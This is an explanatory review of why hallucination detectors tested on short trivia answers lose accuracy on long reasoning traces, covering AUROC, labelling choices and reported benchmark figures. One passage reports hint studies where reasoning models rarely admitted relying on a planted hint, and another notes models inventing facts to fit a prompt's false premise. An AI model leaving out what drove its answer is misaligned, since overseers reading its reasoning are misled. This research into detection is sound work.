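# Why hallucination detectors validated on short answers break on long reasoning traces

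## How detectors are validated on short answers

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and some of what it writes is false. Researchers call this hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-weight model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

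Researchers have no agreed definition of hallucination. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, cite a survey that found 31 different frameworks, and they count any error a model makes as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use the term for plausible falsehoods, and mention that another common definition is output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, focus more narrowly on confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so they change when the model answers again. This excludes misconceptions that the model repeats every time. The broad definition that suits both trivia and long reasoning is content that a model states as true but that is false or unsupported.

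Reasoning models write a long text, called the reasoning trace, between the question and the final answer. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) treat a trace as a sequence of steps, where a step is the smallest unit of reasoning visible in the text, such as a numbered line, a bullet point or a one-sentence inference. Traces vary widely in length, and 200 steps is not unusual. In *TRACE* (2026), gpt-oss-120b averaged 30 sentences per trace, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 124 in one experiment and 197 in another. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports an average of 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens, for a smaller model on ten hard maths questions. DeepSeek-R1's responses to the maths problems in *Learning to Reason* (2025) were much longer, averaging about 15,500 tokens.

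A detector is any procedure that scores how likely an output, step or claim is to be wrong. A system can use the score to decide whether to withhold an answer, warn the reader or search for better evidence.

### The usual protocol

Researchers have mostly tested detectors on short factual questions because short answers are easy to mark. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) explain that in question answering they could establish which answers were correct without the expensive human evaluation that a task like summarisation needs. The experiment that Farquhar and colleagues ran the following year shows the full procedure.

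Validating a detector begins with a set of questions that have known answers. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the most popular sets, with 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. Its reference answers are mostly single words or very short phrases. Farquhar and colleagues drew 400 test questions from TriviaQA and 400 from each of four other sets: SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (elementary-school maths problems). They withheld any supporting passages that came with the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages.

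The researchers then prompted the model to answer each question with "a single brief but complete sentence", and the answers averaged 96 characters. They generated one answer per question at a low temperature, which keeps the model close to its most likely words, and treated it as the model's real answer. They also generated ten more at a higher temperature for the detectors that need several samples.

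GPT-4 then labeled each answer. It received the question, the reference answer and the model's low-temperature answer, and replied yes or no to whether the two answers meant the same. For the TriviaQA question about which European country has fado as its national music, "Portugal" is correct, and so is any sentence that means the same. Other studies use more mechanical methods. Kuhn and colleagues, for example, accepted an answer if its wording overlapped enough with the reference. Every such shortcut mislabels some answers. Orgad and colleagues also drop the questions that a model refuses to answer.

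Finally, the detector scores each question without access to the reference answer, and the researchers check how well the scores separate wrong answers from right ones. With sampling methods, the label applies to one particular answer, while the score comes from the other samples and so describes the question as a whole. This difference rarely matters much when answers are one sentence long.

The routine has hardly changed since. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) use TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open. For each question, they label one low-temperature answer and score nine further samples. Their models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and answer directly.

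### Ranking and calibration

The standard measure of how well a detector separates wrong answers from right ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four right answers scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one wrong and one right answer, in which the wrong answer scores higher. There are 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all four right answers, and the ones at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than every right answer except the one at 0.7. That makes 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

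AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't determine which threshold to use. In this example, flagging every answer that scores above 0.5 catches two of the three wrong answers and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the third wrong answer without adding a false alarm. On real data, catching more wrong answers usually means raising more false alarms, and two detectors with equal AUROC can perform quite differently at the threshold a user needs.

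Calibration, a separate property, is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. The seven scores above average 0.46, and three of the seven answers (0.43) are wrong, so as probabilities of error the scores are about right overall. Dividing them all by ten would make them useless as probabilities but leave the AUROC at 0.83. Language models' stated confidence tends to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, which averaged 88%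 confidence and 79% accuracy and were most overconfident on hard questions. Detection studies often don't measure calibration. Kuhn and colleagues give as a reason that a model assigns a probability to one exact string of tokens, whereas a calibration measure would need the total probability of every way of phrasing the right answer. Reasoning adds a further difficulty, because confidence can be measured before or after the thinking. *CALIBER* (2026) treats the early figure as confidence that the model can solve the question at all, and the late one as confidence that this particular answer is correct.

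### Three families of detector

Detectors differ mainly in where their signal comes from, and Li and colleagues sort them along much the same lines as here.

Sampling methods ask the model the same question several times and score how much the answers differ in meaning. The best-known such score is semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the capital of France as an example. Answering "Paris" three times suggests that the model has learned the fact, while answering "Naples", "Rome" and "Berlin" suggests a hallucination.

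Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token. A trained probe needs only one answer and adds almost no computation, though training it usually takes a set of labelled examples.

Verifiers are models or pipelines that read an output and judge whether it is correct. Some work from the text alone, while others, such as SAFE and FActScore, split the text into claims and look up evidence for each.

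Farquhar and colleagues' main result shows why people came to trust such methods. Across 30 pairings of question set and model, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, while three competing methods, one of them a probe, scored between 0.687 and 0.698. Semantic entropy needed no labelled examples, and its average for each model was between 0.78 and 0.81. These results are good evidence about sentence-length answers but almost none about reasoning, since the models had to answer even the maths problems in a single sentence.

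### What the protocol takes for granted

Short answers have five convenient properties that the protocol never has to check. A 200-step trace strains every one of them.

1. The output holds one claim. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, describe the short-answer setting in just these terms: one or two sentences with a single atomic claim. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy is most natural for a sentence with one proposition and trickier for longer passages. When they turned to short biographies, they first had to break 21 of them into 150 separate claims, about seven apiece. A 200-step trace can hold hundreds of claims, mixed in with plans, questions and false starts that claim nothing at all.

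2. One label covers all of it. If the sentence about fado names the wrong country, the whole answer is wrong and there is nothing left to mark. The biographies already break this pattern: 45 of the 150 claims were false, and a single verdict on a biography would hide which ones. Obeso and colleagues argue that a detector for long text has to locate the false segments, because true and false claims sit side by side. The data behind *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) give an idea of the mixture in reasoning, with more than 40,000 hallucinated steps among some 200,000, or roughly one in five. In a 200-step trace the label on the final answer leaves nearly all the steps unmarked, and a right answer may follow from steps that include bad ones.

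3. Sampled outputs are comparable in meaning. Two one-sentence answers normally either say the same thing or they don't. Even here there are awkward cases. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the exact date, and the method of Farquhar and colleagues counted these as different meanings and raised a false alarm. Traces are far worse, since, as *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) points out, a model can vary its intermediate steps and still reach the same answer. Ten 200-step traces would almost never match as wholes, so a strict comparison would put each in a group of its own, give every question the same score and bring the AUROC down to 0.5. The easy way out is to compare only the final answers. Zollicoffer and colleagues observe that it then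 becomes hard to tell whether a score measures the quality of the reasoning or mere agreement at the end.

4. The signal sits in a few answer tokens. Orgad and colleagues trained probes at many positions in a model's output and found the strongest signal at the "exact answer tokens", the ones whose alteration would change whether the answer is correct. In a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, that means "Hartford". *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) builds on the same finding and concentrates its analysis on such tokens. Kossen and colleagues read a single position, either the last token of the prompt or the last token of the answer. In a 200-step trace the answer tokens are a handful among thousands, and a mistake at step 57 has no obvious token that gives it away. The reasoning may also blur the signal at the answer itself. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories* compared one model's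 activations on the same answers with and without a trace, and found that the trace sometimes made hallucinations harder to detect.

5. Items are independent. A wrong answer about fado has no bearing on the next trivia question, so 400 questions amount to something like 400 separate trials. The steps of a trace lean on one another. If step 12 copies 36 as 63, each later step that uses the figure may follow correctly from the one before and still be false. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* accordingly treats hallucination in a trace as a state that develops over many steps, where most earlier work looks for a single faulty event. Forty false steps in a 200-step trace may therefore come from one slip and its consequences, and a detector that catches all forty has perhaps passed one test rather than forty.

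## Deciding what counts as an error in a trace

A detector for short answers looks for one thing, a wrong answer. Someone who moves it to reasoning traces has to choose among at least five targets:

- a wrong final answer, whatever the steps look like
- a false claim, where a step states something untrue
- an invalid inference, where a step doesn't follow from the question and the steps before it
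- an inherited error, where a step follows correctly from an earlier wrong step
- a corrected error, which the model later notices and fixes

False claims and invalid inferences often occur together, but one can occur without the other. In "36 is even, so it is divisible by 4", the conclusion is true but the inference is invalid, because 30 is also even and is not divisible by 4.

### One trace under five labels

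Suppose a school buys 36 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 150 pencils. How many are left? A model might reason like this:

1. The total is 36 × 12, which is 36 × 10 plus 36 × 2.
2. 36 × 10 = 360.
3. 36 × 2 = 62.
4. So the school bought 360 + 62 = 422 pencils.
5. After handing out 150, it has 422 − 150 = 272 left.
6. Wait, 36 × 2 is 72, not 62.
7. So the school bought 360 + 72 = 432 pencils.
8. That leaves 432 − 150 = 282, so the answer is 282.

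| What the detector should find | Steps that qualify | Verdict on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | none | clean |
| False claim | 3, 4, 5 | hallucinated |
| Invalid inference | 3 | hallucinated |
| Inherited error | 4, 5 | hallucinated |
| Error that the model never corrects | none | clean |

Step 3 contains the only new mistake. The arithmetic in steps 4 and 5 is correct, but both steps are false because the school didn't buy 422 pencils and doesn't have 272 left. The model retracts the mistake in step 6, and nothing after that depends on the wrong figure.

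Suppose a detector flags only step 3. It has found every invalid inference, a third of the false claims and none of the inherited errors. If the test has only one label per trace, based on the final answer, any flag on this trace counts as a false alarm.

In arithmetic, false claims and invalid inferences are hard to tell apart, and studies classify them differently. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) counts maths errors as factual errors and has a separate label for contradictions and inferences that don't follow. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) started with separate labels for mathematical and logical errors, but merged them for scoring because models often confused the two.

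### Inherited and corrected errors

Inherited errors are hard to spot because the step itself is valid and the mistake lies in an earlier step it relies on. Mukherjee and colleagues, who link each step to its premises in a graph, call these accumulation errors and call fresh mistakes native errors. They asked language models to classify the steps of wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems. Given all the earlier steps, Llama 3.1 70B identified 61% of native errors but only 12% of inherited ones, and GPT-4o identified 48% and 13%. The models got no credit for labelling an inherited error as native, so some of the gap may come from misclassified errors rather than missed ones. The reference labels also came from a model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and the researchers found problems with 5 of the 71 error labels they checked.

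*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the issue by discarding everything after the first wrong step, which would end the pencil trace at step 3 and lose the correction. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step wrong if it uses the earlier error to advance the argument, but not if it only restates the reasoning so far. Steps 4 and 5 would both be wrong under that rule.

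*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) treats steps 4 and 5 the same way, but also counts a step as correct if it fixes an earlier mistake or starts a new approach free of errors. The researchers tested whether existing process reward models (verifiers trained to score every step of a solution) could handle such recoveries. The training data for these models usually include wrong solutions only up to the first error, so they contain few examples of successful corrections. The researchers collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one without errors and one with errors fixed in later steps. In judging whether each solution was correct, the best of three models scored 0.98 on the first set and 0.88 on the second. The other two fell from 0.93 to 0.59 and from 0.79 to 0.27.

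Those drops are failures only if a repaired solution counts as correct. Under a stricter rule, many of the same verdicts would be correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs a language-model auditor to mark the reasoning as flawed if any earlier step is invalid, even when the answer is right. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research, accepts an explicitly corrected error but not an unresolved contradiction in a required argument. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes removing whatever the model has retracted and judging the derivation that remains. The pencil trace fails the first test and passes the other two.

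Whether to count a mistake that the model later corrects depends on what the score is for. Someone checking a finished solution can reasonably ignore it. A system that monitors the model as it writes has to score a mistake at step 5 before the model can correct it at step 6.

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* handles this by giving each step two labels. The first records whether the step itself introduces an error, and the second records whether the reasoning so far has gone off track. In the pencil trace, the second label would switch on at step 3 and off at step 6. The problem looks much larger or smaller depending on which label is used. For a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, 14% of steps were labeled as hallucinated and 28% as off track, while 48% of final answers were wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 39%, 59% and 73%.

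The dataset can't contain a right answer that rests on an uncorrected error, because the researchers threw out any trace whose last off-track label disagreed with the final answer.

### Right answers from wrong steps

In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students with competition experience graded solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to competition problems. The models got 117 of 146 final answers right, but the graders found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 right answers but no sound solutions. The graders applied a strict standard. They required every step to follow from the problem and the earlier steps, and they counted generalising from a pattern in a few examples as guessing.

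Two larger studies relied on automated judgements. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, depending on the model. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a panel of language models to check a newer system, nemotron-3-super, on the 2026 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. The panel found at least one real defect in 505 of the 1,536 traces with right answers, or 33%. Traces with right answers averaged 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal, while traces with wrong answers averaged 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal. The researchers warn that these are the panel's opinions rather than ground truth. If the panel is right, a perfect detector of faulty steps would flag a third of the traces with right answers, and a test that used final-answer labels would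 count those flags as false alarms.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that had a right answer and an error in the reasoning. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it before concluding. Seven errors concerned side claims, and another seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to affect the conclusion. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for the answer. The sample is small, and annotators in the pilot disagreed most about exploratory reasoning. Still, the same traces yield 24 cases of flawed reasoning if any error counts and two if only the lack of a valid argument counts, so a rate of "right answers for wrong reasons" means little without the labelling rule.

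### When reflection reinforces an error

In the pencil trace, the model looked back and fixed its mistake, but looking back can also reinforce a mistake. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this using Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that specify internet protocols. RFCs suit this because their contents are public, stable and easy to check.

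The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 answer each question five times and sorted the questions by the results. One group had 439 questions about true facts, such as which RFC a given document replaced. The model got each one wrong at least four times, and its answers were consistent with one another. A second group had 484 "why" questions with three false facts planted in each, where at least four of the five answers failed to correct all three. The controls were 500 "why" questions without planted errors that the model always answered correctly, and 92 questions where it always corrected the planted errors.

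Under human supervision, GPT-4o-mini then labelled the claims in the traces and counted reflections, which are moments when the model that wrote the trace assesses its own reasoning. The table gives averages per trace, except in the last row.

| | Correct answers, no planted errors | Wrong answers, true facts | Wrong answers, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.25 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
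| Reflections | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Repetitions of each key false claim | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

One trace shows how each round of reflection can make an error look better supported without adding any evidence. Asked which document RFC 3866 replaced, the model misidentified RFC 3866 as a standard for email headers. It actually covers language tags in a directory protocol. The model repeatedly expressed doubt about which older email standard was involved, but kept the false title each time. It then wrote out what it presented as the official page for RFC 3866, including the false title, and concluded that the document had replaced nothing.

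The model corrected or rejected 74% of the planted errors, but sometimes it then invented new "facts" that made the question's premise seem reasonable. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards agreeing with the prompt.

However, reflection wasn't always harmful. In the group with true facts, the model eventually corrected or rejected 54% of its own false claims. The higher reflection counts don't prove that reflection causes hallucination. The wrong answers in that group came from look-up questions, while the controls were open-ended "why" questions, and a model may well reconsider more often when it can't recall a document number. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that they based their account of rising confidence on reading traces rather than measuring confidence.

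They also tried to correct errors where they first appeared. They took 70 traces, 40 of them with hallucinations, and found the first false statement in each of the 40. They inserted a correction before, at or after that point, deleted the rest of the trace and had a model continue. The continuations incorporated 71.83% of the edits, but only 22.5% of the attempts reversed the hallucination. Earlier edits had more effect than later ones.

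This looks like strong evidence that traces resist correction, but there are other possible explanations. The full DeepSeek-R1 wrote the original traces, while a distilled model with 14 billion parameters wrote the continuations and may have known less. A trace with seven false claims can also go wrong in many other ways. *FoE* (2026) reports more encouragingly that correcting the root error substantially reduced the errors that grew out of it, whereas correcting one of its descendants left the root to produce more. Both studies favour early correction, but Lu and colleagues set a stricter test by requiring a final answer free of factual errors. Anyone labelling traces should therefore check that the later steps actually use the corrected value. In the pencil trace, step 6 would not have counted as a correction if step 8 had gone back to 422.

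Lu and colleagues tested seven existing detectors on their data. Five of them, including scores based on token probabilities, attention and hidden states, had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.53, which is about as good as guessing or slightly worse. SelfCheckGPT, which checks an output against other samples, reached 0.71, and semantic entropy reached 0.85. Lu and colleagues write in their introduction that every method except the best scored below 55%, but SelfCheckGPT's 0.71 contradicts that.

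The 0.85 is higher than the 0.79 that semantic entropy averaged on short answers in the original work by Farquhar and colleagues, although the questions and models differ too much for a direct comparison. The result doesn't show that semantic entropy fails on traces. Its clearest drawback here was computation time, which reached two hours for a text of 1,014 tokens. But some hallucinated traces had lower semantic entropy than correct ones, because the model kept returning to the same false claim. The consistency-based methods also reached only 42.86% accuracy on the questions about true facts, partly because the researchers had kept only questions that the model got wrong in a consistent way, and these methods are worst at catching consistent errors.

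### What the trace leaves out

All these targets concern steps that the model wrote down, but a trace need not record everything that shaped the answer. Researchers often test this with hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which the prompt begins with a remark that a Stanford professor favours an answer, chosen at random from the options the model didn't pick the first time. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace reflects that. Chen and colleagues (2025), cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), found that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

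The other 80% of traces can still be useful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and points out that a trace may mention a hint that had no influence. But a detector that reads only the text can find only the errors that the model writes down. Suppose the pencil question had come with a note saying that the teacher expected 282. The model might have rechecked its multiplication only because 272 didn't match the note, and the eight steps would read the same.

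## Measuring how much accuracy is lost when a model reasons first

The most direct way to measure the loss is to run a detector on the same questions twice, once when the model answers straight away and once when it reasons first. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) did this with eight detectors and four open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*. They got the models to reason with chain-of-thought prompting, which adds an instruction such as "Think about it step by step" to the question. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 reasons by default, so they made it answer straight away by inserting an empty reasoning block before the answer.

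### Multiple-choice questions

The researchers began with a pilot on multiple-choice questions, where a detector can read the probability that the model gives each option. They also measured the entropy of those probabilities, which is high when the model spreads probability across the options and near zero when it puts almost all of it on one. The table gives each figure first without step-by-step reasoning, then with it. AUROCs in this section are percentages, so 50 is no better than guessing.

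| Model and questions | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.41 → 87.94 | 67.70 → 4.86 | 78.15 → 70.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.26 → 72.38 | 82.56 → 5.45 | 73.11 → 68.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU | 54.62 → 77.36 | 80.74 → 10.56 | 71.78 → 64.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.50 → 97.67 | 23.96 → 6.63 | 85.98 → 77.39 |
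| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.16 → 94.96 | 26.33 → 13.50 | 79.75 → 74.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 80.79 → 91.57 | 46.94 → 21.39 | 79.97 → 76.07 |

Accuracy rose and AUROC fell in every row. AUROC also fell in all twelve comparisons that used the other two reasoning prompts, one of which has the model list subproblems first.

Some of these drops could be noise. Llama got only about 27 of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions wrong after reasoning, and with so few wrong answers the AUROC could be off by roughly ten points either way. The MMLU results are much more reliable, because that set has 14,042 questions and the drops of 4 and 8 points are well beyond sampling error.

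### Why wrong answers start to look certain

Suppose a model would conclude B in six of every ten traces it might write for a question, and C in the other four. Before any reasoning, an ideal probability for B would be 60%. But each finished trace argues for one option, so by the time the model writes its answer, that option has a probability close to 100%, whether it is right or wrong. In symbols,

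P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace),

where the sum runs over all the traces the model might write. A detector that reads the answer's probability after one trace sees only the last factor. Most of the uncertainty is now in the first factor, the choice of trace.

Cheng and colleagues took the ARC-Challenge questions that the distilled DeepSeek model still got wrong after reasoning, and plotted the probability of its chosen option with and without reasoning. Wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities without reasoning, but with reasoning their probabilities were about as high as those of answers in general.

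*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found the same pattern in models' confidence in their chosen option, which rose when they reasoned before answering and rose more when the answer was wrong. Calibration got worse for most of the models because they gave more wrong answers with high confidence.

If the uncertainty has moved into the trace, a detector should be able to find it there. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested this on models that answer questions about images. The entropy of the answer had an AUROC of 89.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answers directly, and 49.2 for the Thinking version on the same data. For the Thinking version, the entropy of the trace reached 78.6, and the length of the trace alone reached 77.6. However, the two models were trained separately, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the 41-point drop.

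### Eight detectors on open-ended tasks

In their main study, Cheng and colleagues used three sets of factual questions (HaluEval, PopQA and TriviaQA) and a set of news articles to summarise. Combining these with four models, three reasoning prompts, two ways of labelling answers and eight detectors gives 768 settings. AUROC fell in 440 of them, or 57%. But they report AUROCs for only 726 settings, because one detector has no results for the distilled DeepSeek model or for the summaries, so the share that fell is 61%.

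The mean changes below cover the plain step-by-step prompt only and come from averaging the published AUROCs.

| Detector | What it scores | Settings where AUROC fell | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Certainty | the model's stated confidence | 42 of 54 | −4.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | whether the model judges that its other samples support the answer | 68 of 96 | −2.8 |
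| Sharpness | token probabilities, adjusted using activations | 68 of 96 | −1.4 |
| Perplexity | token probabilities | 64 of 96 | −1.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | contradictions between samples | 56 of 96 | −1.8 |
| Hidden Score | spread of activations within one answer | 53 of 96 | −0.2 |
| EigenScore | spread of activations across samples | 48 of 96 | −0.5 |
| Attention Score | attention patterns within one answer | 41 of 96 | +0.4 |

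Detectors that ask the model to assess itself lost the most accuracy. When one model was asked to name Walter Matthau's first film, it gave a wrong answer and added that it was relying on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". Its stated certainty can rise from 0.2 to 1.0 in such a case. Repeated sampling still gave some warning, since the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples for one detector and 1 of 20 for another.

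Cheng and colleagues conclude that detectors based on consistency between samples are the most robust to reasoning, while those based on internal states are more fragile. Their figures only partly support this. The attention score uses internal states, yet its AUROC fell least often. It was already a weak detector without reasoning, usually with an AUROC below 65, so it had less room to fall. The researchers also write that perplexity consistently does worse than the newer detectors without reasoning, and that reasoning removes the newer detectors' advantage. But for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, with labels based on meaning, perplexity already had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors without reasoning, at 79.25.

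*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured how well agreement among sampled answers separates right answers from wrong ones, with reasoning on and off. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, reasoning lowered the AUROC from 92.7 to 87.6 for models with 32 billion parameters and from 90.2 to 83.8 for models with 8 billion. Multiple choice limits how high this score can go, because a model that guesses is sometimes right by luck. But the paper calculates that the limit on GPQA was lower with reasoning off, so it can't explain why reasoning did worse.

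### How much the 440 declines prove

If reasoning made no difference, about half of the 768 settings, or 384, would show a decline by chance. If the settings were independent, the standard deviation would be about 14, so 440 declines would be four standard deviations above that. Using the 726 settings in the tables instead, 440 would be nearly six standard deviations above half.

But the settings are far from independent. Each result without reasoning serves as the baseline for three prompts, so one baseline that is high by chance can produce three declines. All eight detectors score the same models on the same questions, and the AUROCs for perplexity and sharpness are often within a tenth of a point of each other. If the 726 settings carried only as much information as 73 independent ones, the excess would shrink to 1.8 standard deviations, which could plausibly be due to chance.

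A count also gives a fall of 0.1 points the same weight as a fall of 20. The average change across all eight detectors under the plain prompt was only −1.3 points, but individual changes were much larger. The attention score fell from 73 to 51 in one setting with the distilled DeepSeek model, while EigenScore rose from 66 to 80 in one with Llama 3.1 70B. The effect is likely to depend heavily on the model, the task and the detector.

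The measured loss also depends on how answers are labelled. AUROC fell in 67% of settings when the researchers labelled answers by matching text, but in only 54% when they compared meanings. Reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HaluEval from 30% to 37% when answers were labelled by matching text, and from 40% to 77% when they were labelled by comparing meanings. The scores from comparing meanings may partly reflect how the model phrases its answers. In a check on 150 samples, the automated scores had rank correlations of only 0.66 to 0.69 with human judgements.

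The published AUROCs also make the detectors look more dependable than they are. None is below 50, even where a score ranked good and bad answers in the wrong order. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a higher hidden score went with better answers on the factual questions and worse ones on the summaries. The researchers seem to have reversed such scores before reporting them, but someone using the detector on new questions wouldn't know when to reverse them. If reasoning lowered a detector's AUROC from 60 to 40, reversing the score would bring it back to 60, and the tables would show no decline.

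The drops on multiple-choice questions and the losses for self-assessment detectors are more convincing than the overall count because they are larger and the shift in probabilities explains them.

### Harder errors or a weaker signal

AUROC can also fall without any loss of signal, because reasoning changes which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers without reasoning. Sixty are careless guesses, each of which the detector scores as more suspicious than 90% of the right answers. The other forty are firm misconceptions, each scored as more suspicious than only 60% of the right answers. AUROC is the average of these percentages over all the wrong answers, which is 78%. If reasoning fixes fifty of the guesses and leaves every other score unchanged, the average over the remaining fifty wrong answers is 66%. AUROC has fallen by 12 points, although the detector handles each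 remaining error as it did before.

This matters because reasoning often replaces most of the errors. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models assessed other models' answers with and without thinking first. On the reasoning category, the outcomes were:

| | Right with thinking | Wrong with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right without thinking | 79.85% | 1.72% |
| Wrong without thinking | 16.58% | 1.86% |

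Thinking removed 90% of the model's original errors, but almost half of the errors it made with thinking were new. Comparing a detector's AUROC with and without thinking therefore mostly compares its performance on different mistakes.

To separate the two explanations, researchers can sort their questions into the same four groups and calculate both AUROCs using only the questions that the model got right both times or wrong both times. Ideally, the wrong answer should also be the same both times. In the invented example, both AUROCs would be 66, and the apparent loss would vanish. If the AUROC still fell, the signal itself would have weakened. The main obstacle is the number of questions needed. If the model gets 1.86% of questions wrong both times, it would take about 5,400 questions to collect 100 such errors.

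Cheng and colleagues don't report this split, so harder errors could account for part of the falls they found. But some evidence suggests that a signal is really lost. Their probability plot follows the same questions in both conditions, and many of the persistent errors had looked doubtful before the model reasoned. The same-answer comparison in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* is stronger evidence, because a different set of errors can't explain its losses. However, those losses appeared only at some layers of the model, and the test covered one set of questions.

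### How older detectors score on reasoning models

In the multiple-choice pilot, the models could write at most 512 tokens of reasoning, far less than reasoning models usually write. Two papers from 2026 tested older detectors on fuller traces, each alongside a new method. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories* introduces ARS, which reshapes a model's activations so that unstable answers stand out. *Reasoning Denoiser* (Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REDE, which removes uninformative steps before a detector runs. Both papers used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B's traces averaged 2,294 tokens and 66 steps on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

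The table shows the AUROCs of nine existing detectors on those questions. The ARS paper has two columns because it repeated its test with a second random choice of test questions.

| Detector | *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories*, first split | *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories*, second split | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 59.72 | 59.28 | 58.17 |
| Verbalized Certainty | 45.37 | 49.88 | 50.37 |
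| Lexical similarity (word overlap between samples) | 58.81 | 59.22 | 52.00 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 52.15 | 50.33 | 53.11 |
| Semantic entropy | 65.60 | 60.54 | 54.35 |
| EigenScore | 55.78 | 68.35 | 49.50 |
| HaloScope (trained on unlabelled activations) | 57.78 | 34.17 | 67.22 |
| Probe trained on labelled answers | 78.66 | 76.40 | 80.42 |
| RACE (consistency of reasoning and answers) | 67.57 | 69.72 | 80.82 |

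Apart from the trained probe, most of the older detectors do little better than guessing. But the two papers report different scores for some of them. Semantic entropy scores 65.60 in one paper and 54.35 in the other, while RACE scores 67.57 in the first and 80.82 in the second.

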